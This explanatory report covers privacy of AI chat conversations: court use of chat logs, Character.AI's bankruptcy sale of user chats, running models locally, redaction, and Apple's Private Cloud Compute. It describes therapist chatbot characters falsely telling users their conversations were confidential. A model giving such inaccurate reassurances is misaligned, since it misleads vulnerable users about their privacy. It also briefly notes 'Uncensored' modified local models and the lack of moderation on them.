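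Companies sometimes make the argument themselves. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy lawsuit because the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying OpenAI might disclose prompts to third parties. Although that defense concerns private companies, prosecutors could quote it.

The question is less urgent for now because the large providers generally expect a warrant before they hand over messages. But they could change that policy, and a constitutional right would apply regardless of company policy.

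### How often chats become evidence

In August 2026 Waldvogel and De Vynck reported that courts had cited or received chatbot logs in 12 cases over the previous two years. The *Post* found the cases by reviewing public records and local news stories, so the count is a minimum. Police and civil litigants don't have to present in court everything they collect, and many cases end without a public hearing or news coverage.

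The companies' own figures suggest that the *Post*'s method misses many cases. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments the content of 84 accounts, seven times the number of cases the *Post* counted over two years. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 listed 17 accounts. Its figures for the first half of 2026 cover requests. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025.

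| Government requests | OpenAI, July–Dec. 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec. 2025 | OpenAI, Jan.–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For content, such as prompts and replies | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| For other data | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, though they are still rare for a service of its size. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It doesn't seem to treat a claim of emergency as sufficient. It also disclosed non-content data, which doesn't include messages, from 307 accounts.

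Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. Authorities use preservation requests to have a company keep data while they seek a warrant, so the company may still have a chat that the user has deleted.

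None of these figures include searches of phones and computers, which may be more common than requests to providers.

### A privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should have the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers, because people increasingly turn to chatbots for the same problems. Mike Morgan, whose law firm represented the teenager suing the social media companies, said a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, parent or friend, without realizing that his messages could end up in an expert's report for the other side. People who know their chats can be used this way may stop asking for help.

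Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told the *Post* that courts are very unlikely to find chats privileged in what she called an "unregulated space". Federal courts can create new privileges, and the Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy in 1996. But every state already had some form of that privilege, so supporters of an AI privilege may have to persuade legislators first.

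The law professor Ira Robbins opposes the idea. In a passage that Rakoff quoted, Robbins argued that existing privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer has a license, owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them. This objection seems stronger against copying attorney-client privilege than against protecting chats in some other way, since legislators could impose duties on AI companies too.

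If chats with AI became privileged, the companies that run the chatbots would probably need to take on new duties. OpenAI can use a chat to choose an ad, which a therapist can't do with a patient's confessions. A privilege without new duties would keep a conversation from a judge but leave the company free to profit from it. It could also help OpenAI keep damaging evidence out of lawsuits, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of Altman's support for it.

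A broad privilege would also exclude useful evidence, such as Schaefer's messages. A narrower one could cover requests for medical, psychological or legal help, with an exception for threats to others. A judge might still have to read disputed chats privately to decide which qualify, as the Texas judge did.

### What a local model would have changed

If Heppner had run an open-weight model on his own computer, the FBI could still have seized the documents from his home. The model still wouldn't have been a lawyer. His lawyers still wouldn't have told him to use it, so under Rakoff's reading of work product, he would probably have lost on that point again.

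With a local model, though, Heppner would have had a better argument for attorney-client privilege. Rakoff distinguished the Claude documents from confidential notes that a client writes to share with a lawyer, because Heppner had first given the contents to a third party. A local model would have involved no third party and no privacy policy. Heppner could have argued that he was using software to write confidential notes for his lawyer, and a court might have agreed.

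With a local model, there is also no company with a copy of the chats to disclose in an emergency or in response to a subpoena, and the third-party doctrine has little to apply to. Investigators need access to the device itself, so the owner is more likely to know about the search and be able to challenge it. An encrypted device can be hard to read, and courts disagree about whether police can force a suspect to unlock one.

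But many programs for running local models save conversations so that users can return to them. Schaefer let the police look through his phone, so his messages would have been just as easy to find if a model on the phone had answered them. In a civil case, users have to produce relevant chats from their own computers as they would any other file. They can choose not to save chats, but a court can punish them for deleting relevant ones once they expect a lawsuit.

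## Character.AI's bankruptcy: conversations offered for sale

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies, the California company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a process for handling a company's debts under court supervision. It offered to sell nearly everything it owned, including its language models and its users' accounts and chats.

Character.AI lets people talk to characters such as cartoon figures, celebrities and supposed therapists. About 12 million people used it each month, for an average of two hours a day. In KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed the bankruptcy on legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. At least seven families had sued over suicides or mental health problems that they linked to the chatbot, according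 to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

### From the filing to the auction

Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, without any user data. Character.AI looked for a separate buyer for the rest, including the app.

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. The conditions included effective age checks, an end to characters posing as therapists or doctors, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The company filed a template sale contract three weeks later that contained none of the nine conditions.

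The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected on October 27. The Trustee argued that the court couldn't approve a sale of customer data without a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge. At first Judge Brendan Shannon only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He later ordered the appointment, and by November 18 the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*).

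On November 14, the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities, but the contract named no parent company or investors. Attorneys general, by then 42 of them, objected that the sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Shannon accepted the opening bid on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

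Smirks and Pangs won the auction, which was set for December 1, with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the terms. About $24.7 million of the bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Even if the whole bid were for the chats, it would come to only about $1.50 per US account.

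| Asset | Would Smirks and Pangs get it? |
|---|---|
| Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Yes |
| IP addresses, and risk scores the company gave to flagged users | Apparently yes |
| Accounts of users under 18, with their data | No, according to the company |
| Language models | Yes, though the states want some left out |

As of December 6, the sale still needed court approval. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the court would decide at a hearing on December 7 and 8. The company expected to complete the sale around December 31 if Judge Shannon approved it.

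### When the law lets a bankrupt company sell data

American bankruptcy law treats customer data as property that a company can sell to pay its debts. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code adds a restriction if the company's privacy policy, on the day it filed, prohibited giving personally identifiable information to outsiders. The company can then sell that information in only two ways:

1. The sale is consistent with the policy.
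2. The Trustee appoints an ombudsman, and the judge approves the sale after a hearing. The judge has to consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown the sale would break another law.

Character.AI argued that it didn't need a privacy ombudsman because its policy already permits the sale, though it said it was willing to accept one "under appropriate circumstances". Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the policy, which says the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The Trustee called this ambiguous because "disclose" doesn't clearly mean "transfer" or "sell".

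The company probably has the better reading of that clause, since a buyer can hardly take over a chatbot service without its accounts. But *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the policy also said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A lawyer could reconcile the two statements, because California's privacy law generally doesn't count a transfer of data along with a bankrupt business as a "sale", but few users would have guessed that.

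Character.AI updated its policy on July 1, while apparently already looking for a buyer, and filed for bankruptcy three months later. Section 363's restriction depends on the policy in force on the filing date, so a company could loosen its policy shortly before filing and then sell data it had collected under stricter promises. The Trustee asked Character.AI to put earlier versions on record and show how it had told users about the changes. Even if the new policy satisfies section 363, consumer protection law may still hold the company to the old promises.

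Another difficulty is that the code's definition of personally identifiable information was written with customer lists in mind. It covers names, email addresses and other details that would identify a person or help someone contact them. A message about depression fits that definition only if it helps identify the writer. The Trustee's objection therefore also mentioned "other sensitive personal information".

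An ombudsman can tell the judge what the privacy policy allows, what users stand to lose or gain, and how to reduce the harm, but the judge makes the decision. Shannon could approve the sale as it stands, attach conditions, exclude some of the data, or block the sale of user data altogether. Thomson had less than three weeks between her appointment and the hearing, very little time to examine the records of 21 million accounts.

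Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, goes too far in calling bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". Section 363 sets limits, though they depend heavily on what the company chose to write in its policy.

### What the characters told users

In tests by consumer groups, one therapist character replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a January 2026 report in which a researcher tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. All five told the researcher the conversation was confidential.

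The language model generated these replies, so they weren't official statements of the company's policy, and a court may give them little weight. But someone who wants to know whether a chat is private will often just ask the chatbot. The company let its characters pose as therapists, whose patients expect confidentiality. It could have trained or instructed the characters to answer accurately. It would be unfair to make users alone bear the consequences of believing the answer.

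### The arguments over the transfer

The company says it isn't selling data to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the app running, and the user data would move with it so people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Some users would be upset to lose characters they had talked to for years, and a buyer would presumably pay much less for an app with no users.

Creditors also benefit from a higher price. *The New Distressed Asset*, by lawyers at Spencer Fane, argues that a failed AI company's data could meaningfully affect how much its creditors recover, but considers such sales legally treacherous. People with unpaid legal claims against a bankrupt company are usually creditors too. A family that sued Character.AI could therefore receive more money if the company sells other families' chats.

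The objectors' best evidence is the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 for its $10 million bid. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent and protecting the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after that. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that data brokers and advertising companies could exploit the chats.

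The states say the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the buyer would have to, but could change its practices if users consented. Shannon could settle this by writing the old policy into his order, although the November contract didn't allow the order to impose obligations the buyer hadn't accepted. In December, the company said that Smirks and Pangs was committed to high privacy standards. If so, the buyer should have little reason to refuse such an order.

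Saubestre also suggested requiring users to opt in before their data goes to the buyer. This seems like a good compromise, because the company's argument about continuity applies only to people who still use the app. The app has about 12 million monthly active users worldwide but more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone, so at least 9 million of those accounts are probably inactive in a typical month. The buyer could ask people for consent when they next log in, and the company could delete the chats of those who never return.

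### Minors' chats and the models trained on them

More than 2.1 million of the US accounts belong to people who registered as under 18. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The restriction was voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General warned in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a buyer could reverse it.

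The terms announced in December exclude minors' accounts and data from the sale to Smirks and Pangs. This is a real concession, and the final bid was still more than three times the opening one, so minors' chats evidently weren't essential to the price. But the exclusion works only if Character.AI knows which users are minors. If 5% of the other roughly 19 million accounts belong to children who gave a false age, the buyer would still get the chats of nearly a million minors. The announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the excluded data, some of which Character.AI may have to keep for lawsuits.

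The models are hard to separate from the chats because Character.AI trains on users' conversations. A buyer could receive a model shaped by a child's messages without receiving the messages. On November 20, the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, goes further, arguing that the court should pause the sale of data and models until it knows how the company built them.

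The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data from young children who used its Kurbo app. The photo app Everalbum had to destroy models built with its users' biometric data. These precedents are useful, but both companies had agreed to settle FTC accusations of wrongdoing. Shannon has no comparable settlement over Character.AI's models, and removing the models would take away much of what the buyer is paying for.

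He could at least have someone examine where the training data came from. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of each model's data sources and the consents that applied. If those records are accurate, Thomson or another expert could use them to identify the models trained on minors' chats.

### Deleting chats before the sale closes

Users can ask Character.AI to delete their data, and many have a right to deletion under state law. The practical deadline is the day the sale closes, because the states say the contract doesn't require the buyer to honor deletion requests. State privacy laws may still require it. California gives companies 45 days to respond, so people there had to ask by November 16 to be sure of a response by December 31, but the company didn't announce the winning bid until December 2.

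Customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe got clearer terms when it went bankrupt in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million people. Many states objected to the company's sale too, and the court appointed a privacy ombudsman. In June 2025, the judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, which nearly two million had already asked to do. Genetic data is in some ways more sensitive than chats, because it can't be changed and reveals information about relatives, but the November contract still gave Character.AI's users fewer written assurances.

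### Exposure by accident

A security mistake can also expose stored chats to strangers. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in readable text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but anyone who had found it earlier could have copied the chats.

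## Running a model at home: the Intelligence per Watt study

If a language model runs on the user's own computer, no AI company has a copy of the conversation to sell, leak or give to a court. The user usually gives up some quality, because most home computers can hold only a fairly small model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, published in November 2025, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI tried to measure that loss by testing local models on about a million questions. By their count, the best local model available in 2023 could handle 23.2% of the questions, and the best in 2025 could handle 71.3%.

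### The models, the questions and the judges

The study counts a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters. The researchers tested more than 20 such models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0 families. They compared these with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three leading closed models of the time. The hardware ranged from Apple's M4 Max chip, in a Mac Studio desktop, to data-center chips such as Nvidia's B200.

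| Source of the questions | Number | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT | 500,000 | A judge model rated the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B |
| NaturalReasoning: questions in subjects such as math and physics | 500,000 | A judge model found that the answer agreed with a reference answer |
| MMLU Pro: multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 12,000 | The model chose the right option |
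| SuperGPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 26,500 | The model chose the right option |

The researchers describe the 71.3% as a rate of wins and ties against frontier models. That is accurate only for the chat prompts, where local models were compared with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. On the other questions, a local model succeeded if its answer was correct, regardless of how the closed models did.

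The scores for individual models are more informative.

| Model | Chat | NaturalReasoning | MMLU Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 77.9% | 87.4% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 64.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% |

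GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-5 on the chat prompts but lost to it by 18 points on NaturalReasoning. It probably won on chat because many of the prompts were too easy to separate good models, or because the judge favored a certain style, rather than because it was the better chatbot. The paper also identifies the judge inconsistently, as GPT-4o in an appendix and as Qwen3-235B in the limitations section. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing its own answers with another model's.

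The 71.3% result came from GPT-OSS-120B on a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory, which is not an ordinary home computer. The 2023 result came from a graphics card with 24 GB, so some of the improvement comes from using a machine with more memory. But GPT-OSS-20B, whose file takes about 12 GB, averaged only five points lower than the 120B model, so most of the improvement seems to be available on cheaper computers too.

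Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, but they count a question as handled if any of the local models got it right, which is a very generous test. On MMLU Pro, which offers ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The models weren't guessing, but a user whose 20 models disagreed still wouldn't know which answer to believe.

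Each of these questions was a single message containing only text. The researchers dropped chat prompts that weren't in English or were longer than 32,000 characters. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the models handle long documents, today's news, coding projects with hundreds of files, or tasks that take an agent many steps.

The paper includes a small test of agents, on 165 tasks that required tools and 80 in a computer terminal. The open model MiniMax-M2.5 solved 37.5% of the terminal tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight Nvidia H100s. The Mac took about 22 seconds per task and the server took 2. This suggests that a model runs much more slowly on a desktop but solves nearly as many tasks. The test doesn't show how far MiniMax-M2.5 was behind GPT-5.

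### Local and cloud chips

The study is named after its measure of efficiency:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

From 2023 to 2025 this rose 5.3-fold. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7.

A weakness of the measure is that it ignores time. An iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model used 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question, while the Mac Studio used 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds. The phone scores seven times as high per watt, but only about twice as high per joule of energy used.

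When both chips ran the same model for one user, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. But a cloud company wouldn't run a B200 for one user. With 64 requests in a batch, the B200's accuracy per joule rose 11 to 20 times. Combining the paper's figures for GPT-OSS-120B gives a B200 with a batch that size about 31 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max.

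This matters for a country's electricity use but hardly affects one person's bill. If each question takes 240 watts for 3.5 seconds, a hundred questions a day would use about 23 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in just over two hours.

### Sending only the hard questions to the cloud

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a system with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. The router had 80.2 million questions to distribute in a day. It sent the easier ones to four small models on M4 Max chips and the rest to Qwen3-235B on Nvidia H200s. A perfect router would send 80.7% of the questions to the small models and use 80.4% less energy than sending everything to the large one. A router that was right 80% of the time would save 64.3% of the energy and 59% of the cost.

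The second result is mostly arithmetic, since 80% of 80.4 is 64.3. The simulation assumes that all misrouted questions go to the large model, so users never get a worse answer. A real router will sometimes send a hard question to a small model without detecting the error, and the user may not notice it either.

The saving also comes mainly from using smaller models, as the researchers acknowledge. A company could get the same saving by running those models in its own data center, where batching would save even more. So the energy figures are a good argument for small models, but not for moving them to people's homes. Control of the data is a better argument for that.

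A router of this kind doesn't protect privacy very well. It would still send about one question in five to the cloud, selected by difficulty. A complicated question about a diagnosis or a divorce is probably more likely to be sent than a request for a poem. Someone who cares about privacy would want the program to ask before sending a question, or to keep certain subjects local even if the answer is worse.

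### The gap in late 2026

All the models in the study are now old. Amazon (2026) more recently compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Ergo, the company's first open-weight model, which it released on December 1. On Amazon's internal coding test, Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo was slightly ahead, at 74.2% against 71.3%.

The internal test is probably the better guide to how a model will perform on new work, because developers can tune a model for a public test, while Amazon draws the internal tasks from its own business and keeps them out of training. An Amazon model might have some advantage on Amazon's code, so the 20-point deficit is more convincing.

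The gap widens as tasks get longer. On Amazon's "Ultra Long Horizon" test, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1%. The scores were much closer on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where Ergo scored 86.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 90.8. Ergo easily beat Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's previous generation, on the internal coding test. People who were happy with a hosted model a generation ago might be happy with Ergo now, if they could run it.

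Few home computers can run Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. TrustList's *Ergo* (2026) gives its size at 4 bits as 626 GB. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026) describes it running on eight linked desktop units with 128 GB of memory each. These use the same chip as Nvidia's DGX Spark, so at the Spark's launch price the eight would cost about $32,000. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), noted that Amazon had optimized Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could initially run it.

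| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware that can run it | Amazon's coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not public | Hosted only | 85.3% |
| Ergo | 626 GB | Eight linked desktops | 65.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 393 GB | Two linked desktops, if compressed further | 51.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 610 GB | A server with eight GPUs | 39.4% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 18–20 GB | A good laptop | Not listed |

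Inkling 2 Small, one of the Inkling models from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, produces about 25 tokens per second on two DGX Sparks, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*. This is a comfortable speed for reading.

The laptop version is harder to judge. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B, another laptop-sized model, on most published coding benchmarks. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code and didn't edit any files. This is a good reason to try a small model on one's own work before trusting its scores.

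Small models can do better on a narrow job with automatic checks. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) had models turn technical documents into structured descriptions, and used software to find errors for the model to repair. With these repairs, models of around 20 billion parameters came close to larger ones. The researchers ran the tests on cloud machines, so they measured quality but not how pleasant the process would be on a laptop.

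### A private setup on an ordinary laptop

Suppose someone has a laptop with 16 GB of memory and wants to ask about a medical problem without telling a company.

1. **Check the memory.** The model can't use all 16 GB. Owen (2026), in *Local LLMs on a 16GB M4 Mac*, puts the default limit for the graphics processor at about 11.45 GB on macOS 15 and 12.7 GB on newer versions. The model and its record of the conversation both have to fit in that.
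2. **Choose a model.** Google's Gemma 4 12B is a reasonable choice. oblivionis (2026), in *Day 06*, lists a 4-bit file of 7.0 GB from Google and a license that allows almost any use. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B is smaller, at 5.7 GB.
3. **Install a program to run it.** LM Studio has an ordinary chat window and can download the model itself. Ollama and KoboldCpp do the same job.
4. **Check that the model still answers with the internet switched off.**
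5. **Find out where the program keeps its chats.** The user can then delete them or make sure that the disk is encrypted.

Long conversations need extra memory, and how much depends heavily on the model. At 32,000 tokens, Owen puts this extra memory at about 1.1 GB for Qwen3.5 9B but 4.6 GB for Mistral's slightly smaller Ministral 3 8B, which uses attention over the full text in every layer.

A MacBook Air with an M4 chip reads 120 GB per second from memory, so a 7 GB model can produce at most 17 tokens per second. A 500-token answer would take at least 29 seconds. Gemma 4 12B doesn't reason at length before answering unless the user turns that on, which keeps the wait shorter.

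With 32 GB of memory, the user could try Inkling 2 Mini. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) lists an independent measurement of 30 tokens per second on a Mac mini with an M5 Pro chip. The software company EXO Labs claims 125 on a more expensive MacBook Pro. Its claims deserve some caution because it also reported 210 on a Mac Studio where an independent test measured 83.

The laptop may also get uncomfortably hot. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) called the model the first local one that made sense as a general intelligence, but also photographed a MacBook with a thermal camera after the laptop became too hot to hold on the lap.

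### What a local model doesn't protect

Most local programs keep a log. LM Studio saves each conversation as a readable file in the folder ".lmstudio/conversations". Ollama's command-line tool keeps the prompts a user has typed in a file called "history". Anyone who can open the user's account on the computer can read these files. If the user backs up the folder to a service such as iCloud or OneDrive, a company also has a copy. Disk encryption protects the files from a thief who takes a switched-off laptop, but not from a family member who knows the password.

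Malware can read the files too, or record the conversation as the user types it. Running a model locally adds some new ways to get infected, since the user has to download a program and a large model file, often from strangers. EFF advises people to check that they are downloading the right app and to research who makes it.

Some programs for running models locally also offer hosted ones. Since 2025, Ollama has offered models on its own servers, which people start from the same program as the local ones. Someone who chooses the most capable model on the list could easily send a private question to a data center without realizing it. The names of Ollama's hosted models include the word "cloud", but not every user will know what that means.

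The program may contact its developer to check for updates or report crashes and usage. This telemetry usually doesn't include the conversation, but it can reveal that someone uses the program and when.

Connected tools are a bigger risk. The search terms a local model sends out can reveal as much as the user's question. An agent may have access to email, files and encrypted messages, and EFF warns that such tools may upload information the user didn't intend to share. People who want a private conversation can turn the tools off, but the model then knows nothing about events after its training.

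### No moderators and no automatic repairs

A local model still has whatever safety training its developer gave it, but no company will be running a classifier to flag a user planning an attack, as OpenAI's classifier did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that misuse such as harassment and misinformation becomes harder to monitor when capable models run locally.

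The safety training doesn't always last long either. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on November 20, 2026, and by November 25 RigBase's guide included a speed test of a modified version labeled "Uncensored".

The lack of moderation is probably harmless or even welcome for an adult with an embarrassing question, but it could be a serious loss for a child or someone in a mental health crisis. A parent who sets up a local chatbot has to provide any supervision that a hosted one would have provided.

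The owner also has to maintain the software. A hosted chatbot gets new models and security fixes without the user doing anything, but an old program on a home computer may not open a new model. Local Model Watch's *koboldcpp v1.126公開* (2026) reports that KoboldCpp gained support for Qwen4-35B-A3B in a December release, so people with an earlier version must update to use that model.

### Removing personal details before they leave

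A local model can also remove personal details from a message before sending it to a better hosted model. For example, a user writes, "My daughter Emma Clarke started epilepsy medication at St Mary's in March." The local model changes this to "My daughter [person 1] started epilepsy medication at [hospital 1] in [month 1]" and sends it to the hosted model with the question. When the reply arrives, the local program replaces any placeholders with the original details.

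The hosted model can still give a good answer without Emma's name. The mention of epilepsy has to stay, and the child's age and other medicines may have to stay too. A filter can't remove facts that the answer depends on, even if they would help identify someone.

It will also miss some details. If it catches each one with probability *r*, independently, the chance that it catches all *n* in a message is:

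chance of a clean message = rⁿ

A filter that catches 95% of details would catch all of them in a message with ten only 60% of the time. Over a long conversation, it will almost certainly miss at least one.

The filter also does little to hide the user from a company that already has an account in the user's name. OpenAI would still know which customer was asking about a daughter with epilepsy. The filter is more useful for protecting other people mentioned in the conversation, such as a doctor's patients or a lawyer's clients.

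Keeping the whole private part of the task at home may be safer. The user could ask a hosted model which side effects of a drug need urgent attention, then have a local model compare the answer with Emma's medical records. The company would see a general question that thousands of people might ask. This takes more effort, and the small model has to be good enough to do the comparison.

### Splitting one model between the laptop and the cloud

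Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, tried running one model partly on the user's device and partly on a server. The device splits the prompt into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers and sends these lists to the server, which does most of the calculation. The device then completes the last step and selects the next token. It also controls how much of the earlier conversation the server may use.

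In a prototype, this took up to 46.1% less time per token than a simpler way of splitting a model, though that comparison doesn't show whether it is faster than an ordinary chatbot. When the model wrote in only one language, the server returned up to 67.4% less data. Li and colleagues report that the model's scores were close to those it got when running entirely in the cloud.

The privacy result is weaker. The server receives the prompt as numbers, never as text, but Li and colleagues say the design gives no formal guarantee of privacy. Encryption protects the numbers in transit, and the server then decrypts them to process them. A curious provider might be able to turn them back into words, since a model normally represents each token with a fixed list of numbers. Keeping some specially trained parts of the model on the device makes this harder, though the researchers don't claim it becomes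 impossible.

The reply seems even more exposed. The device sends each token it chooses to the server, which needs it to continue the calculation, so a provider that knows the model's vocabulary could apparently read the whole answer. An answer that begins by explaining the side effects of an epilepsy drug reveals most of the question.

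## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other ways to hide a prompt from the operator

Splitting a model between a laptop and a server still gives the server enough data to reconstruct much of the conversation. Another approach is to let the server read the prompt while trying to prevent the people who run it from doing so. Apple has done this since 2024 with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for its on-device models.

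Systems of this kind rely on confidential computing and attestation. Confidential computing uses hardware that isolates and encrypts data while a program is using it, so the machine's operator can't read it. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that shows which software it is running. Apple's first PCC servers have the same aim, but they use Apple's own chips, with security features adapted from the iPhone, instead of the confidential-computing products other companies sell.

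Outsiders usually can't check whether a company keeps its promise not to log prompts. The company may also break that promise by accident, for example if an engineer copies data off a failing server during an outage. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which the phone checks the server before sending anything.

### How a request reaches the server

1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. It also presents a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid without showing who sent it.
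2. Apple's load balancer suggests a small group of servers that are probably free. It knows which model the request needs but nothing about the user.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation. A security chip in the server signs a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log of approved releases, and sends nothing if it isn't there.
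4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it.
5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data.

The relay receives the user's IP address but can't read the request, while the server can read the request but doesn't receive the IP address. If the prompt includes the user's name, the server processes that too.

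If the software fails to delete data from the disk, the data still becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server creates new random keys for its storage each time and never saves the old ones. Apple also left out the remote access tools that engineers normally use to examine a running server.

### Apple's five requirements

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward, even in logs |
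| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the privacy promises, and they don't depend on outside equipment such as load balancers |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no special way in, even to fix an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can examine the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software |

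The fourth requirement is the least familiar. Apple assumes that a very capable attacker might take over a server, and tries to make sure that the attacker can't choose whose requests arrive there. If PCC has *N* servers and the phone encrypts each request for *k* of them, the most that one compromised server could read is:

share of requests exposed ≤ k ÷ N

Apple hasn't published these numbers. With 10,000 servers and groups of ten, the limit would be 0.1%. At that rate, someone who made ten requests a day would have a 97% chance of encrypting at least one of them for the bad server within a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰). The attacker might not receive that request, and would have to guess the sender from the text. So the design is good at preventing surveillance of a particular person, but it offers a weaker guarantee that nobody ever reads a stray message.

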